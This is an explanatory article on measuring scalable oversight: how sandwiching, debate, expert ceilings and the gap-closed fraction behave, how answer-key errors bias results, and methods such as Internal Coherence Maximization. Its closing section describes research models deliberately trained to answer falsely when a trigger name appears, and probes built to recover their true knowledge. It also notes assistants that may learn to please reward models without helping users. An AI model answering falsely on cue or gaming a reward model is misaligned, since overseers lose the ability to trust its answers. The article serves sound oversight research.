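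Hiding a story from the judge is a poor model of a supervisor who has all the facts but can't follow the reasoning. Giving this supervisor more to read won't help much, so researchers can't set the ceiling by giving the same judge the missing information. They have to use experts, a trained model or a perfect score instead.

The evidence for debate is also much weaker when the judge sees everything the debaters see, as on six of Kenton and colleagues' tasks, which included mathematics, logic and science questions. They consider two of their judges the most informative on the text-only tasks, because the other two were either too weak to benefit or as strong as the debaters. On the six tasks, one of the two most informative judges did somewhat better with debate than alone, and the other showed no statistically significant difference.

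The judges' mistakes suggest why. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates about logic puzzles in which their strongest judge had picked the wrong answer. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error of its own, even though it had all the information it needed and the debater on the correct side had often pointed out the flaw in the other's argument.

In the hidden-story experiments, by contrast, much of the benefit came from the quotes. Khan and colleagues found that a language-model judge was most accurate when it saw only the debaters' quotes, less accurate with quotes and arguments together, and least accurate with arguments alone. So the 62% is good evidence that debate can pass on facts that a judge can check, but little evidence about whether debate can help a judge with an argument that is too hard for them. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotes, a debater defending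 the wrong answer could invent a different story.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* uses human judges who lack expertise in the subject. It creates the gap between judges and debaters in several ways, each with its own limitations, to avoid relying on one artificial handicap. This is closer to the situation that motivates the research, but makes it harder to tell which part of the gap a method has closed.

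### When models overtake the experts

GPQA is a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, designed to be hard to answer even with a web search. Its Diamond subset contains 198 questions that two experts both answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. *GPQA Diamond* (2026), a leaderboard page, lists a score of 69.7% for PhD-level experts on this subset. The page cites no source, so the figure is only a rough guide, but it is close to the upper limit of 72% that Hase and colleagues cited for similar questions.

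In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model of that name had scored 96.0% on the same subset, taking the best result at any effort setting. Random guessing among four options would score 25%. With that as the floor and the experts as the ceiling, the gap fraction is

(96.0 − 25) / (69.7 − 25) = 71.0 / 44.7 = 159%

A sandwiching experiment would use the score of real non-experts as the floor, but the fraction is above 1 for any floor below 69.7%. Its exact size means very little because it depends on the floor. With a floor of 50%, for example, the same model's fraction would be 234%.

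The fraction becomes misleading once the floor is also above the experts' score. The leaderboard gives DeepSeek V4, a weaker model, a score of 84%, which is 14.3 points above the experts. If this model supervised a student that scored 96%, the gap fraction would be 12/(−14.3), or −84%, even though the student beat its supervisor by 12 points. A student that fell to 80% would have a fraction of +28%. Because a negative denominator reverses the ranking of methods, researchers then have to replace the ceiling.

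A key made by experts can show that a model is better than experts because the people who write a question can choose one whose answer they already know or have worked out carefully, and others then check it. An expert who sees the question for the first time has none of these advantages. The key can therefore be more accurate than any one expert, and it remains useful after models score above the expert ceiling. But it will stop being useful once scores get high enough. At 96.0%, a model misses only about eight of 198 questions, few enough that errors in the key could account for a good part of them.

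The choice of experts also changes the result. Diamond includes only questions that both of the experts who checked them got right, so those experts would score 100% on it. The 69.7% must therefore be other people's score. With 100% as the ceiling, the model's gap fraction is 71/75, or 95%, instead of 159%. This fraction can't exceed 100%, but only because the ceiling is a perfect score.

Cotra anticipated that models would eventually outperform all humans on some tasks, and suggested giving both experts and non-experts the best available AI assistance. For stock picking, researchers could train one model on feedback from hedge-fund analysts and another on feedback from ordinary people, with the same AI tools for both groups. If the tools make up for the lack of expertise, the two models should behave alike. A large difference would mean that the ordinary people still lacked something. Agreement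 is weaker evidence, since both groups could have accepted the same mistake from the same assistant.

### Testing the procedure rather than the model

One reasonable defence of expert ceilings, even after models have passed them, is that a sandwiching experiment tests a supervision procedure, and the particular model hardly matters. Researchers can test the procedure on an older model that is still worse than the experts, then apply it to newer ones. Cotra argues that if a procedure works in several subjects and for people at several skill levels, without help from experts, there is no particular reason for it to fail when models go from slightly worse than the best humans to slightly better.

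This is convincing for models that are only slightly better than the experts. The experts take no part in the supervision, so nothing changes for the supervisors when the model overtakes the experts. A supervisor who can't code is in much the same position whether the model is slightly worse or slightly better than the best programmer.

Supervisors' success depends on how far the model is ahead of them, and that distance keeps growing. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises a study by Engels and colleagues that tested oversight in four games, including debate and detecting hidden flaws in code. Debate had the highest success rate for a given difference in strength, but in every game the success rate fell as the supervised system became stronger.

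Khan and colleagues made their models more persuasive, for example by generating several arguments and keeping the one most likely to convince a judge. Judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were. An experiment with weak models could therefore have made consultancy look better than it would be with strong ones. Kenton and colleagues also found that stronger debaters helped judges, but the effect was small and less clear on tasks without a hidden article.

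So a gap fraction measures how well a procedure works at one difference in ability between supervisor and model. Researchers who rely on this defence should keep the supervisors and the task fixed, measure the fraction with models of several strengths, and report whether it falls. If one procedure beats another at every strength, that is good evidence for preferring it, even if neither fraction would hold for a much stronger model.

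Expert knowledge can also enter the procedure indirectly, just as correct test answers can shape a weak-to-strong method. Bowman and colleagues describe a cycle in which non-experts work with the model until they are satisfied, experts score the result, and the researchers revise the procedure and try again. Because the procedure is meant to work the first time without experts, a score on a new task that nobody used during development is more informative.

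### What to check in an expert ceiling

A reader should first find out whether anyone measured the experts' error rate on the same questions and in the same format. The 90% for MMLU was a guess, and the 89% for Khan and colleagues' human judges came from other people and a broader set of questions. It also helps to know why the experts made mistakes. If they lacked knowledge, a model can overtake them. If the questions were ambiguous, there may be little left to gain. Kenton and colleagues examined 12 wrong judgements on questions about common misconceptions and found that six of the questions were ambiguous. (Errors that the experts share with the supervisors need separate treatment, because they can affect the whole fraction.)

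Agreement between experts shows how much the ceiling depends on which experts took part. If two experts often disagree, a ceiling based on one of them could easily have been several points higher or lower. A panel will usually score higher than its average member, so researchers should compare a panel with a group of supervisors. Some researchers drop the questions on which experts disagree. This gives a cleaner answer key, but the fraction of the gap closed then applies only to questions with clear answers, and the hardest cases for supervision are likely to be among those dropped.

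The time allowed can change both the floor and the ceiling. On QuALITY, the floor came from people with five minutes and the ceiling from people with no time limit, so reading time accounted for much of the gap. On harder questions, an expert with a whole day and a library may do much better than one with ten minutes. A report should state how long the experts and supervisors each had and what they could look up.

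The experts whose scores set the ceiling should not have written or checked the answer key. Someone who wrote a question will usually agree with its official answer, even when that answer is wrong. Experts who see the questions for the first time will probably score lower, but the answers marked wrong can help identify errors in the key as well as the experts' own.

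## Calculating what errors in the answer key do to the fraction

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that the answer key is correct. Real keys contain mistakes, and each mistake can change all three scores in the gap fraction. Sometimes these changes cancel and leave the fraction the same, and sometimes they turn a fraction of 0.5 into 1.0. The result depends more on which models make the same mistakes as the key than on how many mistakes the key contains.

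### The score a model gets from a flawed key

Most weak-to-strong experiments use questions with two possible answers, which makes the effect easy to calculate. Suppose the key is wrong on a share η (eta) of the questions, a model is wrong on a share e, and both are wrong together on a share q. The model scores a point whenever its answer matches the key. That happens when both are right, on 1 − η − e + q of the questions. It also happens when both are wrong, because with two options there is only one wrong answer to give. Together:

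measured score = 1 − η − e + 2q

So a model gets a point it doesn't deserve whenever it makes the same mistake as the key, and misses a point it deserves whenever it is right and the key is wrong.

The gap fraction uses only differences between scores, so η drops out:

measured gain = true gain + 2 × (student's q − supervisor's q)

measured gap = true gap + 2 × (ceiling's q − supervisor's q)

Small differences in q can change PGR a lot when the gap is narrow. One of the gaps that Lang and colleagues measured on school science questions was 9.6 percentage points. If the student in that comparison shared one more percentage point of errors with the key than the supervisor and the ceiling model did, its PGR would be about 21 percentage points too high.

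### Independent errors cancel

Errors in the key are independent of a model's errors if the key is wrong equally often on the questions the model gets right and on those it gets wrong. Then q = ηe, and for a model with true accuracy a the formula becomes

measured score = η + (1 − 2η) × a

Errors in the answer key change every model's measured accuracy by the same linear function, so the gain and the gap are both multiplied by 1 − 2η and their ratio doesn't change.

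If a supervisor, a student and a ceiling model have true accuracies of 70%, 80% and 90%, the true fraction is 0.5. (These numbers and the variations below are invented for illustration.) If 10% of the key is wrong and the errors are independent, the measured scores are 66%, 74% and 82%. The gap between supervisor and ceiling shrinks from 20 points to 16, and the student's gain over the supervisor shrinks from 10 points to 8, so the fraction is still 0.5.

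Errors in the answer key make the estimate noisier. When the student and the supervisor give the same answer to a two-answer question, either both score or neither does, so only the questions on which they differ affect the gain. A key error on one of those questions gives the point to the wrong model. These errors shrink the average gain but leave its random variation about the same. With 10% of the key wrong, the gain shrinks to 80% of its true size, so a researcher needs about 1/0.8², or 1.6, times as many questions for the same precision. With 25% wrong, the researcher needs four times as many. With half the key wrong, the expected gain is zero whatever the models' true accuracies, so adding questions doesn't help.

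Independence is a strong assumption. It can fail even without copying, because both models and the people who write answer keys make more mistakes on hard questions. Suppose half the questions are hard and all the key's errors are among them, so the key is wrong on 20% of the hard questions. The supervisor misses 10% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones, the student misses 5% and 35%, and the ceiling model misses 5% and 15%. Their overall accuracies are still 70%, 80% and 90%, but their measured scores are 70%, 77% and 83%, which makes the fraction 0.54 instead of 0.5. This bias is small, and larger ones require a closer connection between the key's mistakes and the models'.

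### Shared errors can push the fraction either way

Such a connection is likely when the people who wrote the key share the supervisor's misconceptions. Human supervisors and labelers may well have similar blind spots, and a student trained on the supervisor's labels will pick up some of them.

In the worked case, suppose the supervisor shares 8 of the key's 10 points of error, the student 6, and the ceiling model only 1. The scores are then 76, 82 and 82, so the fraction is 6/6, or 1.0, even though the student has really covered only half the distance to the ceiling. This happens because a model loses a point when it corrects a mistake that is also in the key. Compared with the supervisor, the ceiling model makes 13 points fewer mistakes that aren't in the key, which raises its score, and 7 points fewer that are, which lowers it, for a net gain of 6. The student makes 8 points fewer of the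 first kind and 2 points fewer of the second, which is also a net gain of 6.

The bias reverses if the ceiling model has learned from the flawed key. Test labels usually come from the same people as the training labels, so a large model can learn their mistakes. Suppose the ceiling model's true accuracy drops to 85%, but it now gives the same wrong answer as the key on 9% of the questions. It scores 93% on this key, more than the 90% a model that answered every question correctly would score, and the fraction falls to 6/17, or about 0.35.

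| Key | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 70 | 80 | 90 | 0.50 |
| 10% wrong, independent errors | 66 | 74 | 82 | 0.50 |
| 10% wrong, errors shared with supervisor and student | 76 | 82 | 82 | 1.00 |
| The same, with a ceiling model trained on the flawed key | 76 | 82 | 93 | 0.35 |

The key's error rate is 10% in the last three rows. Knowing that rate alone wouldn't tell a reader which of them applies.

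When questions have more than two options, a model and the answer key can both be wrong without matching, so the model gets fewer undeserved points. Errors in the key still cancel out of the fraction if they are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options.

### How often keys are wrong

MMLU, the set of exam questions that Bowman and colleagues used for sandwiching, is one of the most closely checked benchmarks. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 5,700 of its questions, and they estimate that 6.49% of all its questions contain an error. These errors include unclear questions and questions with several right answers, as well as wrong keys. They are concentrated in some subjects, such as virology, where 57% of the questions checked had an error and 33% had a wrong answer in the key.

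When Gema and colleagues kept only the sound virology questions, one model rose from 16th place to first. On the full set, the best model had scored 60% and the 28th 55%, so small changes were enough to reorder the models. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), an earlier check of ten widely used test sets, puts the average error rate at 3.3% or more, yet the models' rankings stayed the same after correction, as one would expect if the errors were roughly independent of the models.

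Two-answer tasks have similar problems. PAWS, which asks whether two sentences mean the same thing, is one of the 22 language datasets in the 2023 weak-to-strong experiments. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) reports wrong labels on 6.2% of a sample of 160 PAWS questions, and on 8% to 21% of samples from three other two-answer datasets. Experts re-labelled only the questions on which a group of language models disagreed with the key. This saves work, but it misses any mistake that the models share with the key. The true error rates are therefore probably higher, and the missed errors are the ones that go into q.

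Human preference data is even noisier. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which trained a model on people's choices between summaries, estimates an agreement rate of 73% for its training labels. Even the researchers agreed with each other on only about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) cites agreement rates of 76% for summaries and 73% for replies to general instructions.

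Different error rates can produce the same agreement rate. If two people err independently and equally often, 73% agreement means that each is wrong about 16% of the time. If one of them is always right, the other is wrong 27% of the time. If they share mistakes, both could be wrong more than 27% of the time and still agree 73% of the time.

In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used software to flag suspicious labels in three human-labelled datasets. It flagged 3.6% of HelpSteer, 39% of HH-RLHF and 48% of SHP. Nobody re-labelled the flagged examples, so these are not measured error rates. If 48% of SHP's labels were wrong, every gap measured against them would appear less than a twentieth of its true size.

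### The reward-model results

The weakest results in the 2023 experiments came from reward modeling, a task whose answer key consists entirely of human preferences. A reward model predicts which of two chatbot replies a person would choose, and developers use its scores to train the chatbot. Burns and colleagues trained both the weak supervisor and the ceiling model on human comparisons that OpenAI had collected for training ChatGPT's reward models.

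Plain training recovered only about 10% of the gap. The PGR almost never exceeded 20%, even when the supervisor was only slightly smaller than the student. Passing the labels up through models of intermediate size helped in chess but made no difference here. Burns and colleagues list the contrast with the language tasks as an open question.

How much errors in the answer key matter here depends on what the reward model is for. If it only has to predict what labelers choose, their choices are correct by definition and the 10% needs no adjustment. Burns and colleagues treat the task this way by making accuracy on the comparisons the goal. But a developer who wants the chatbot to give better replies cares which reply is actually better, and labelers can be wrong about that.

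Under the second reading, the derivation rules out random errors in the test labels as the cause. If labelers sometimes click the wrong reply or pick one at random, the gain and the gap shrink by the same proportion, so a true fraction of 50% is still measured as 50% on average. Such noise could scatter the results but couldn't keep nearly every pair of models below 20%. Errors the answer key shares with the supervisor and student, as in the third row of the table, can't be the cause either, because they raise the fraction.

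Random errors in the training labels differ from errors in the answer key because they affect what the models learn. They are also an unlikely cause, since *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* reports that randomly swapping the preferred and rejected replies in the training data did not significantly affect reward models' performance.

Three explanations remain, and they can be true together. The simplest is that the student really did learn little. Burns and colleagues found that the PGR rose by 10 to 20 percentage points when they first trained the student on the text of the conversations, without the preferences, and gave the ceiling model the same extra training. With "cheating" early stopping on the correct labels as well, it reached 30–40%. So the student probably had relevant knowledge that plain training failed to bring out. (Some of the replies in that text came from people or stronger models,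 which may have helped.)

The kind of mistakes a supervisor makes could explain why plain training failed. Burns and colleagues made several sets of weak labels with the same error rate but different errors, and the PGR varied greatly. Students could avoid copying random mistakes, but they easily learned systematic ones. When the researchers wrote the weak label into each question, making it trivial to copy, the average PGR on the language tasks fell from around 20% to almost zero. If small models' mistakes about preferences are easy to copy, a PGR of 10% may be about right.

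The ceiling model may also have learned the labelers' biases, perhaps a preference for confident replies even when they are wrong. Part of the gap would then consist of biases that no student should learn. This alone could not lower the fraction from 0.5 to 0.1 in the worked case. If the supervisor's and student's errors are independent of the key's, the fraction would fall only to 8/34, or 0.24, even if the ceiling model matched the flawed key on every question.

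The last explanation is that the supervisor learned some of these biases from its own training on human choices, and the student lost points by dropping them. Combined with a biased ceiling model, this is enough to explain the result. If the supervisor shares 6 points of the key's errors, the student 2 and the ceiling model 9, the scores are 72, 74 and 93. The fraction is then 2/21, or 0.10, for the same student that closed half the gap in the first row of the table.

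There is some evidence against this last explanation. Burns and colleagues found that on all their tasks students often agreed with their supervisors, in many cases more often than the supervisors were right, so the students copied mistakes. On preference data the comparison exaggerates the copying, because noise in the key lowers the supervisor's measured accuracy without affecting its agreement with the student. Larger students also agreed with their supervisors less. The student's failure to learn is probably the main cause, but 10% could be quite inaccurate as a measure of how well it judges replies. Careful experts could settle much of this by re-labelling the comparisons on which the three models disagree.

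Newer work has the same ambiguity. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) also trains reward models on weak labels, and both its supervisor and its ceiling model learn from preference labels that it treats as correct. Anthropic's AI agents also reached their 0.97 on chat preferences.

### Imperfect reference tests in medicine

Medical researchers have dealt with this problem for decades. They evaluate a new diagnostic test by comparing it with an established one, the reference, which may miss cases or raise false alarms. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* explains that the comparison usually understates the new test's accuracy if the two tests err independently, but that the bias can go either way if they err on the same patients. A strong overlap in their errors makes the new test look better than it is.

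*A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an invented example in which the reference test detects only half of the people who have typhoid but produces no false positives. The new test detects 80% of people with typhoid. If its misses are independent of the reference's, its measured detection rate is also 80%. If the two tests tend to miss the same patients (a correlation of 0.4), the measured rate rises to 96%, because the reference also misses most of the patients the new test misses, which leaves them out of the comparison.

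Independent errors do harm in medicine because doctors need to know a test's actual accuracy, and there is no ratio in which the errors could cancel. For instance, culture (growing bacteria from a sample) is a common reference for campylobacter infection, but it misses some infected patients. *Different latent class models were used and evaluated for assessing the accuracy*, a study of 623 patient samples, found that this reference made all the newer tests look worse than they were, because the comparison counted a correct detection as a false alarm whenever culture had missed the infection.

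The closest parallel to preference data is a test, such as reading a scan, where both the result and the reference it is checked against depend on human judgement. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* corrects for this using kappa, a measure of how far readers agree beyond chance, and recommends having several experts interpret the same cases. These methods deal with inconsistent readers, but they can't reveal a mistake that all the readers make.

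*Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* simulated several standard corrections for errors in the reference and found that all performed poorly when the new test and the reference erred together, a situation they were never designed for. A researcher who corrects a gap fraction with a published error rate for the key takes the same risk, because the correction assumes that errors are independent, and the fraction doesn't need correcting when they are.

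### Re-labelling a sample

The remedy is to measure the shared errors, which requires better labels for some of the questions.

1. Score the supervisor, the student and the ceiling model with the existing key, and keep their answers to every question.
2. Draw a random sample of questions and set aside those on which all three models agree. On a two-answer task, these questions add nothing to the gain or the gap, whatever the correct answer is.
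3. Have experts label the rest without seeing the old label or any model's answer. They should first work independently and then discuss their disagreements. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the researchers' agreement with each other rose to about 95% on comparisons they had discussed.
4. Compute the gain and the gap from the new labels, and count how often each model was wrong together with the old key. The counts show why the fraction changed.
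5. Compute a confidence interval by resampling the questions many times and recalculating the fraction each time.

Researchers should avoid re-labelling only the questions on which a model contradicts the key, because this finds the errors that lowered the model's score but leaves in place those that raised it.

Researchers also need to measure shared errors for each model separately. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, demonstrates this for AI judges, which often replace a fixed key. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the usual correction, which comes from epidemiology, to these judges. It uses a sample that people have also labelled to estimate how often the judge accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones. A single set of estimates may not suit every model. On a set of biology questions, Fiedler found that one judge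 scored 0.38 when marking one model's answers but 0.09 when marking another's, on a scale where 1 is a perfect judge and 0 a useless one. In this case, using the same estimates to correct both models' results could lead researchers to conclude with high confidence that the worse model was better.

Suppose a researcher applies the procedure to the last row of the table, where the true accuracies are 70%, 80% and 85%, on a test of 2,000 questions. The student differs from the supervisor on 20% of the questions, the ceiling model differs from the supervisor on 30%, and all three agree on 62%. The experts then have to label the remaining 38%, or 760 questions. The corrected fraction is 10/15, or 0.67, with a 95% interval of about 0.55 to 0.79. With 500 questions, they would have to label only 190, but the interval would widen to about 0.4 to 0.9.

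The corrected fraction is 0.67, not the 0.5 in the first row, because re-labelling the test doesn't fix a ceiling model that was trained on bad labels. The ceiling model's true accuracy is 85%, but training on correct labels would have raised it to 90%. So 0.67 is an upper bound. Using a perfect score as the ceiling gives a lower bound of 10/30, or 0.33. The lower bound depends on the supervisor's actual accuracy, so the experts also have to label some of the questions on which all three models agree. The researcher can then report that the student closed between 0.33 and 0.67 of the gap, widening the range at both ends for sampling error. If the experts can't settle some questions, the researcher can calculate the bounds twice, once with those questions decided in the student's favour and once against it, and report the wider range.

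## Testing on tasks whose answers are known without human judgement

Re-labelling a sample helps only if the experts who do it get the answers right. Some tasks don't need experts, because the answers are known independently of anyone's ability to do the task. For example, people are poor at telling from a blog post whether a man or a woman wrote it, but many bloggers state their gender, so researchers can check guesses against what they state. Tasks like this let researchers score a model reliably even on questions that people often get wrong, but they don't always provide a ceiling for the gap-closed metric.

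### Five sources of answers

| Source of the key | Example | Is there a ceiling? |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | The best move in a chess puzzle | Yes. Labels are cheap enough to train a ceiling model, and a perfect score is possible |
| Recorded fact | The gender a blogger reported | Yes, from a trained model. A perfect score may be impossible |
| Formal proof | Whether a computer accepts a proof | Usually not. Nobody knows how many of the problems have a proof within reach |
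| Later event | Whether a company goes bankrupt next year | Usually not. Nobody knows how predictable the events are |
| Planted property | A bug that someone added to a program on purpose | Yes. The researchers know what they planted |

A perfect score is possible on tasks where a program computes the answers, because the program itself gets one. If the answers are recorded facts, such as the gender of a blog post's author, the input may not contain enough information for a perfect score.

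The same problem is worse when the task is to predict later events. Suppose every event in a test has a 70% chance of going one way. Even a forecaster who knew all the chances would be right only 70% of the time. If guessing scores 50% and a method scores 65%, the method has closed 75% of the gap to the best achievable score, but only 30% of the gap to a perfect score. In practice nobody knows the chances. Researchers could train a ceiling model on past events, but a model whose training data covers those events may have memorized the outcomes. Using only new events avoids this, but researchers have to wait for the answers.

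### Chess puzzles

Chess had the most reliable answer key of the three kinds of task in the 2023 weak-to-strong experiments. The puzzles came from Lichess, which uses a chess program to find the best moves. Burns and colleagues gave their models the moves that led to a position and asked for the next one. The weak supervisor trained on 50,000 puzzles and then labelled another 50,000 for the student. The test used 5,000 more.

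The PGR on chess puzzles was close to zero with the smallest supervisors, but could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were similar in size. For a given supervisor, it fell as the student grew, whereas on the language tasks it rose. Errors in the answer key are unlikely to explain the poor chess results, since a chess program rarely gets a puzzle wrong. This makes them easier to interpret than the poor results on human preferences, where the key may be wrong.

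Because small steps in size from supervisor to student worked better than large ones, Burns and colleagues tried bootstrapping. The weak supervisor labels puzzles for a slightly larger model, which then labels new puzzles for an even larger one. Using two intermediate models between the supervisor and the final student improved the PGR, especially for the largest students.

Some students fine-tuned on labels from very weak supervisors played worse than the same model without any fine-tuning, because the labels were so poor. The models had seen many games between fairly strong players in pretraining, so they could already find good moves. The gap fraction for these students is negative if it is measured from the model's score before fine-tuning instead of the supervisor's score.

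### How Internal Coherence Maximization works

Weak-to-strong training still needs a supervisor. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method without one, called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). A pretrained model labels the training questions itself and is then trained on those labels. The researchers need correct answers only to check whether the method worked.

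ICM searches for a set of labels that fit together well. To measure the fit, it hides one label, shows the model all the other questions with their labels, and records the probability that the model gives to the hidden one. It does this for every label and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities. It also counts contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same maths problem as correct, or ranking A above B and B above A. The score to maximise is

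score = α × (sum of log probabilities) − (number of contradictions)

where α, usually 50 at the start, sets the balance between the two terms. The penalty for contradictions is there because giving every question the same label would also make each label easy to predict. When Wen and colleagues removed the penalty on a dataset of chat responses, this almost always happened.

Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds one up gradually:

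1. Choose a few questions at random, typically eight, give them random labels and fix any contradictions.
2. Choose another question and give it the label that the model finds most likely, given the labels so far. This can be a question that already has a label, which allows the search to correct early mistakes.
3. If the new label contradicts an existing one, try every consistent way of labelling the two questions and keep the one with the highest score.
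4. Keep the change if it raises the overall score. If it lowers the score by d, keep it with probability exp(−d/T), where T shrinks as the search goes on.
5. Repeat until the questions have labels, then train the model on them or put them in its prompt as examples.

Step 4 stops the search from settling too early on a poor set of labels. With the published settings, a change that lowers the score by 2 has an 82% chance of being kept at the first iteration and a 21% chance after a thousand iterations. On average, the search needed between two and four iterations per question.

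The procedure does not specify which concept the researchers want the model to apply. Wen and colleagues illustrate this with the claims "honesty is more harmless than lying" and "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests". Labeling both true or both false is consistent, but a pretrained model assigns a higher probability to both being true. ICM therefore depends on the model already having the right concept, and on that concept being the most natural way for the model to sort the examples.

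### ICM's results by source of key

The main tests used Llama 3 models. In the table, the floor for author gender is chance, and the floor for the other tasks is approximately the model's score without training. The ceiling is the score of the same model trained on outside labels.

| Task | Source of the key | Floor | ICM | Ceiling | Gap fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two blog posts a man wrote | Bloggers' own reports | 50% | 79.7% | 80.5% | 97% |
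| Whether a maths solution is right (GSM8K) | Known solutions, with another model checking the steps | 48% | 77.0% | 78.1% | 96% |
| Whether a claim is true (TruthfulQA) | The dataset's reference answers | 60% | 90.9% | 92.0% | 97% |
| Which of two chat responses is better (Alpaca) | Votes of four people | 50% | 68.0% | 65.5% | 116% |

A model might reach such high fractions because it can learn well despite mistakes in its training labels. Wen and colleagues tested this by training models on labels that were as accurate as ICM's but had random errors. These models did substantially worse, so the particular labels ICM chose seem to matter.

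Author gender is the most informative task here because the key doesn't depend on the judgement of people who are bad at the task. (The researchers chose it to study hidden abilities, not to make models better at guessing gender.) Some bloggers may have given the wrong gender, but if those errors are independent of the models' errors, they cancel out of the fraction. People scored about 60%, so the same result gives very different fractions depending on the ceiling:

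- trained model: (79.7 − 50) / (80.5 − 50) = 29.7/30.5, or 97%
- people: (79.7 − 50) / (60 − 50) = 29.7/10, or 297%
- perfect score: (79.7 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 29.7/50, or 59%

ICM therefore achieved between 59% and 97% of the possible improvement. The 297% shows that the model did far better than people, but its size is unreliable because the human score comes from only 100 test questions and has a standard error of about five points. If people's true accuracy were 65%, the fraction would be 198%, and at 55% it would be 594%. The same people scored 53.8% on 48 training examples, which would make it 782%.

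The Alpaca result is harder to interpret. Its ceiling model learned from labels that each came from one person, while the test key used four votes per question. The 116% may therefore only mean that individual labels were poor training data. The model may also share some of the voters' biases, which would raise the 68.0%. The gender result doesn't have this problem, because its key didn't depend on anyone's impression of the text.

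Wen and colleagues also built a task that they expected ICM to fail. They paired poems so that exactly one in each pair mentioned the sun, and defined that one as better. The models were asked only which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance, so its gap fraction is about 0. The researchers knew the answers, but a model has no reason to associate good poetry with the sun. The fractions of 96% and 97% therefore apply to concepts the models already had and readily used.

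### Comparing two assistants without a key

Wen and colleagues also tried ICM on Claude 4 Sonnet, a commercial model. They used a version of ICM adapted to longer texts to label 5,000 pairs of responses by which was more helpful, harmless and honest. They then trained one reward model on these labels and another on high-quality human labels, and used each to train an assistant.

The assistants' new responses had no answer key, so a third reward model, based on the larger Claude 4 Opus, scored them. The two assistants scored about the same on average, but the one trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code.

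In this comparison, the Opus reward model gave the two assistants about equal scores. That is useful to a company that already trusts the reward model and wants to know whether it could have avoided paying for human labels. It doesn't show how good either assistant was, because both could have learned to write responses that reward models score highly but that are no better for users.

The scoring may also have favoured one assistant. If the Opus reward model learned from human labels, it may share mistakes with the assistant trained on such labels. It may also share mistakes with the ICM assistant, because both come from closely related pretrained models. Either bias could have hidden a real difference, and we can't tell from the scores alone which was larger. A gap fraction would be even less informative, because the same reward model would have to score the floor and the ceiling too.

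The researchers tested the reward models on RewardBench, a set of response pairs whose preferred responses are known. With Claude 4 Sonnet and 5,000 training pairs, ICM's reward model averaged 0.79, lower than the one trained on human labels. On two of the hardest parts, most reward models were close to chance, while the one trained on human labels reached 0.66. Human labels therefore had an advantage on RewardBench, even though the assistants tied in a comparison that had no answer key. The researchers could have checked part of that tie directly, because known answers and software tests can often show whether a response about maths or code is right.

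### Machine-checked proofs

A proof checker can determine whether an argument is valid even if no mathematician has read it. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Some came with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. A day later, OpenAI removed three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised another 14.

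The 722 manuscripts form 372 families, each of which can include several proofs or consequences of the same result, so they can't be counted as 722 solved problems. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. If each family solves one of them, the release covers about 9% of the problems, and the machine-checked main results cover about 4%.

The 9% could be too high, because some of the unchecked proofs may be wrong. It could also be too low, because the model may have solved more problems than OpenAI published. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI published only the results it considered significant enough. The 4% is safer as a lower bound, but someone still has to check that each formal statement matches the original problem, which Lean can't do.

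Neither percentage measures how close the model came to its limit, because nobody knows how many of the 4,000 problems it could have solved. The machine-checked results cover about 16% of what was possible if such a model could find proofs for 1,000 of the problems, but 78% if it could find them for only 200. Human experts can't provide the ceiling either. On problems that nobody had solved before, their score and the floor are both zero, so calculating the fraction of the gap closed would mean dividing by zero.

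Knowing how many problems the model attempted is still valuable. OpenAI published ten results in August, in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, but Willison (2026) noted that the company hadn't said how many problems it had tried without success. With a full list of the problems, researchers could give them all to another model and compare how many machine-checked proofs each model produced. This would show which model is better without requiring a ceiling.

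Problems with known solutions have the opposite difficulty. First Proof is a set of ten research problems whose authors had already solved them, so the ceiling is known to be ten out of ten. But OpenAI says in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it is hard to establish whether the answers are correct without expert review, so measuring how close a model came to the ceiling again depends on human judgement.

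### Models that answer falsely on cue

Researchers can also create the answer key by planting the property they want to detect. This is particularly useful for testing methods that detect dishonesty. A false answer doesn't show that a model was dishonest, because the model may lack the correct answer. Researchers therefore need cases where they know both that the answer is false and that the model has the correct one.

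In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer differently depending on a name in the prompt. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make a particular kind of mistake when it mentioned Bob. On addition problems, for example, Bob's answer is "true" if the proposed sum is the correct one with its first digit raised by one. Training each of eight base models on each of 12 datasets produced 96 "quirky" models.

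The researchers then trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to tell true statements from false ones. In the main test, they trained the probes only on easy questions with Alice in the prompt, then tested whether the probes could recover the correct answers to hard questions with Bob in the prompt. They measured this by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

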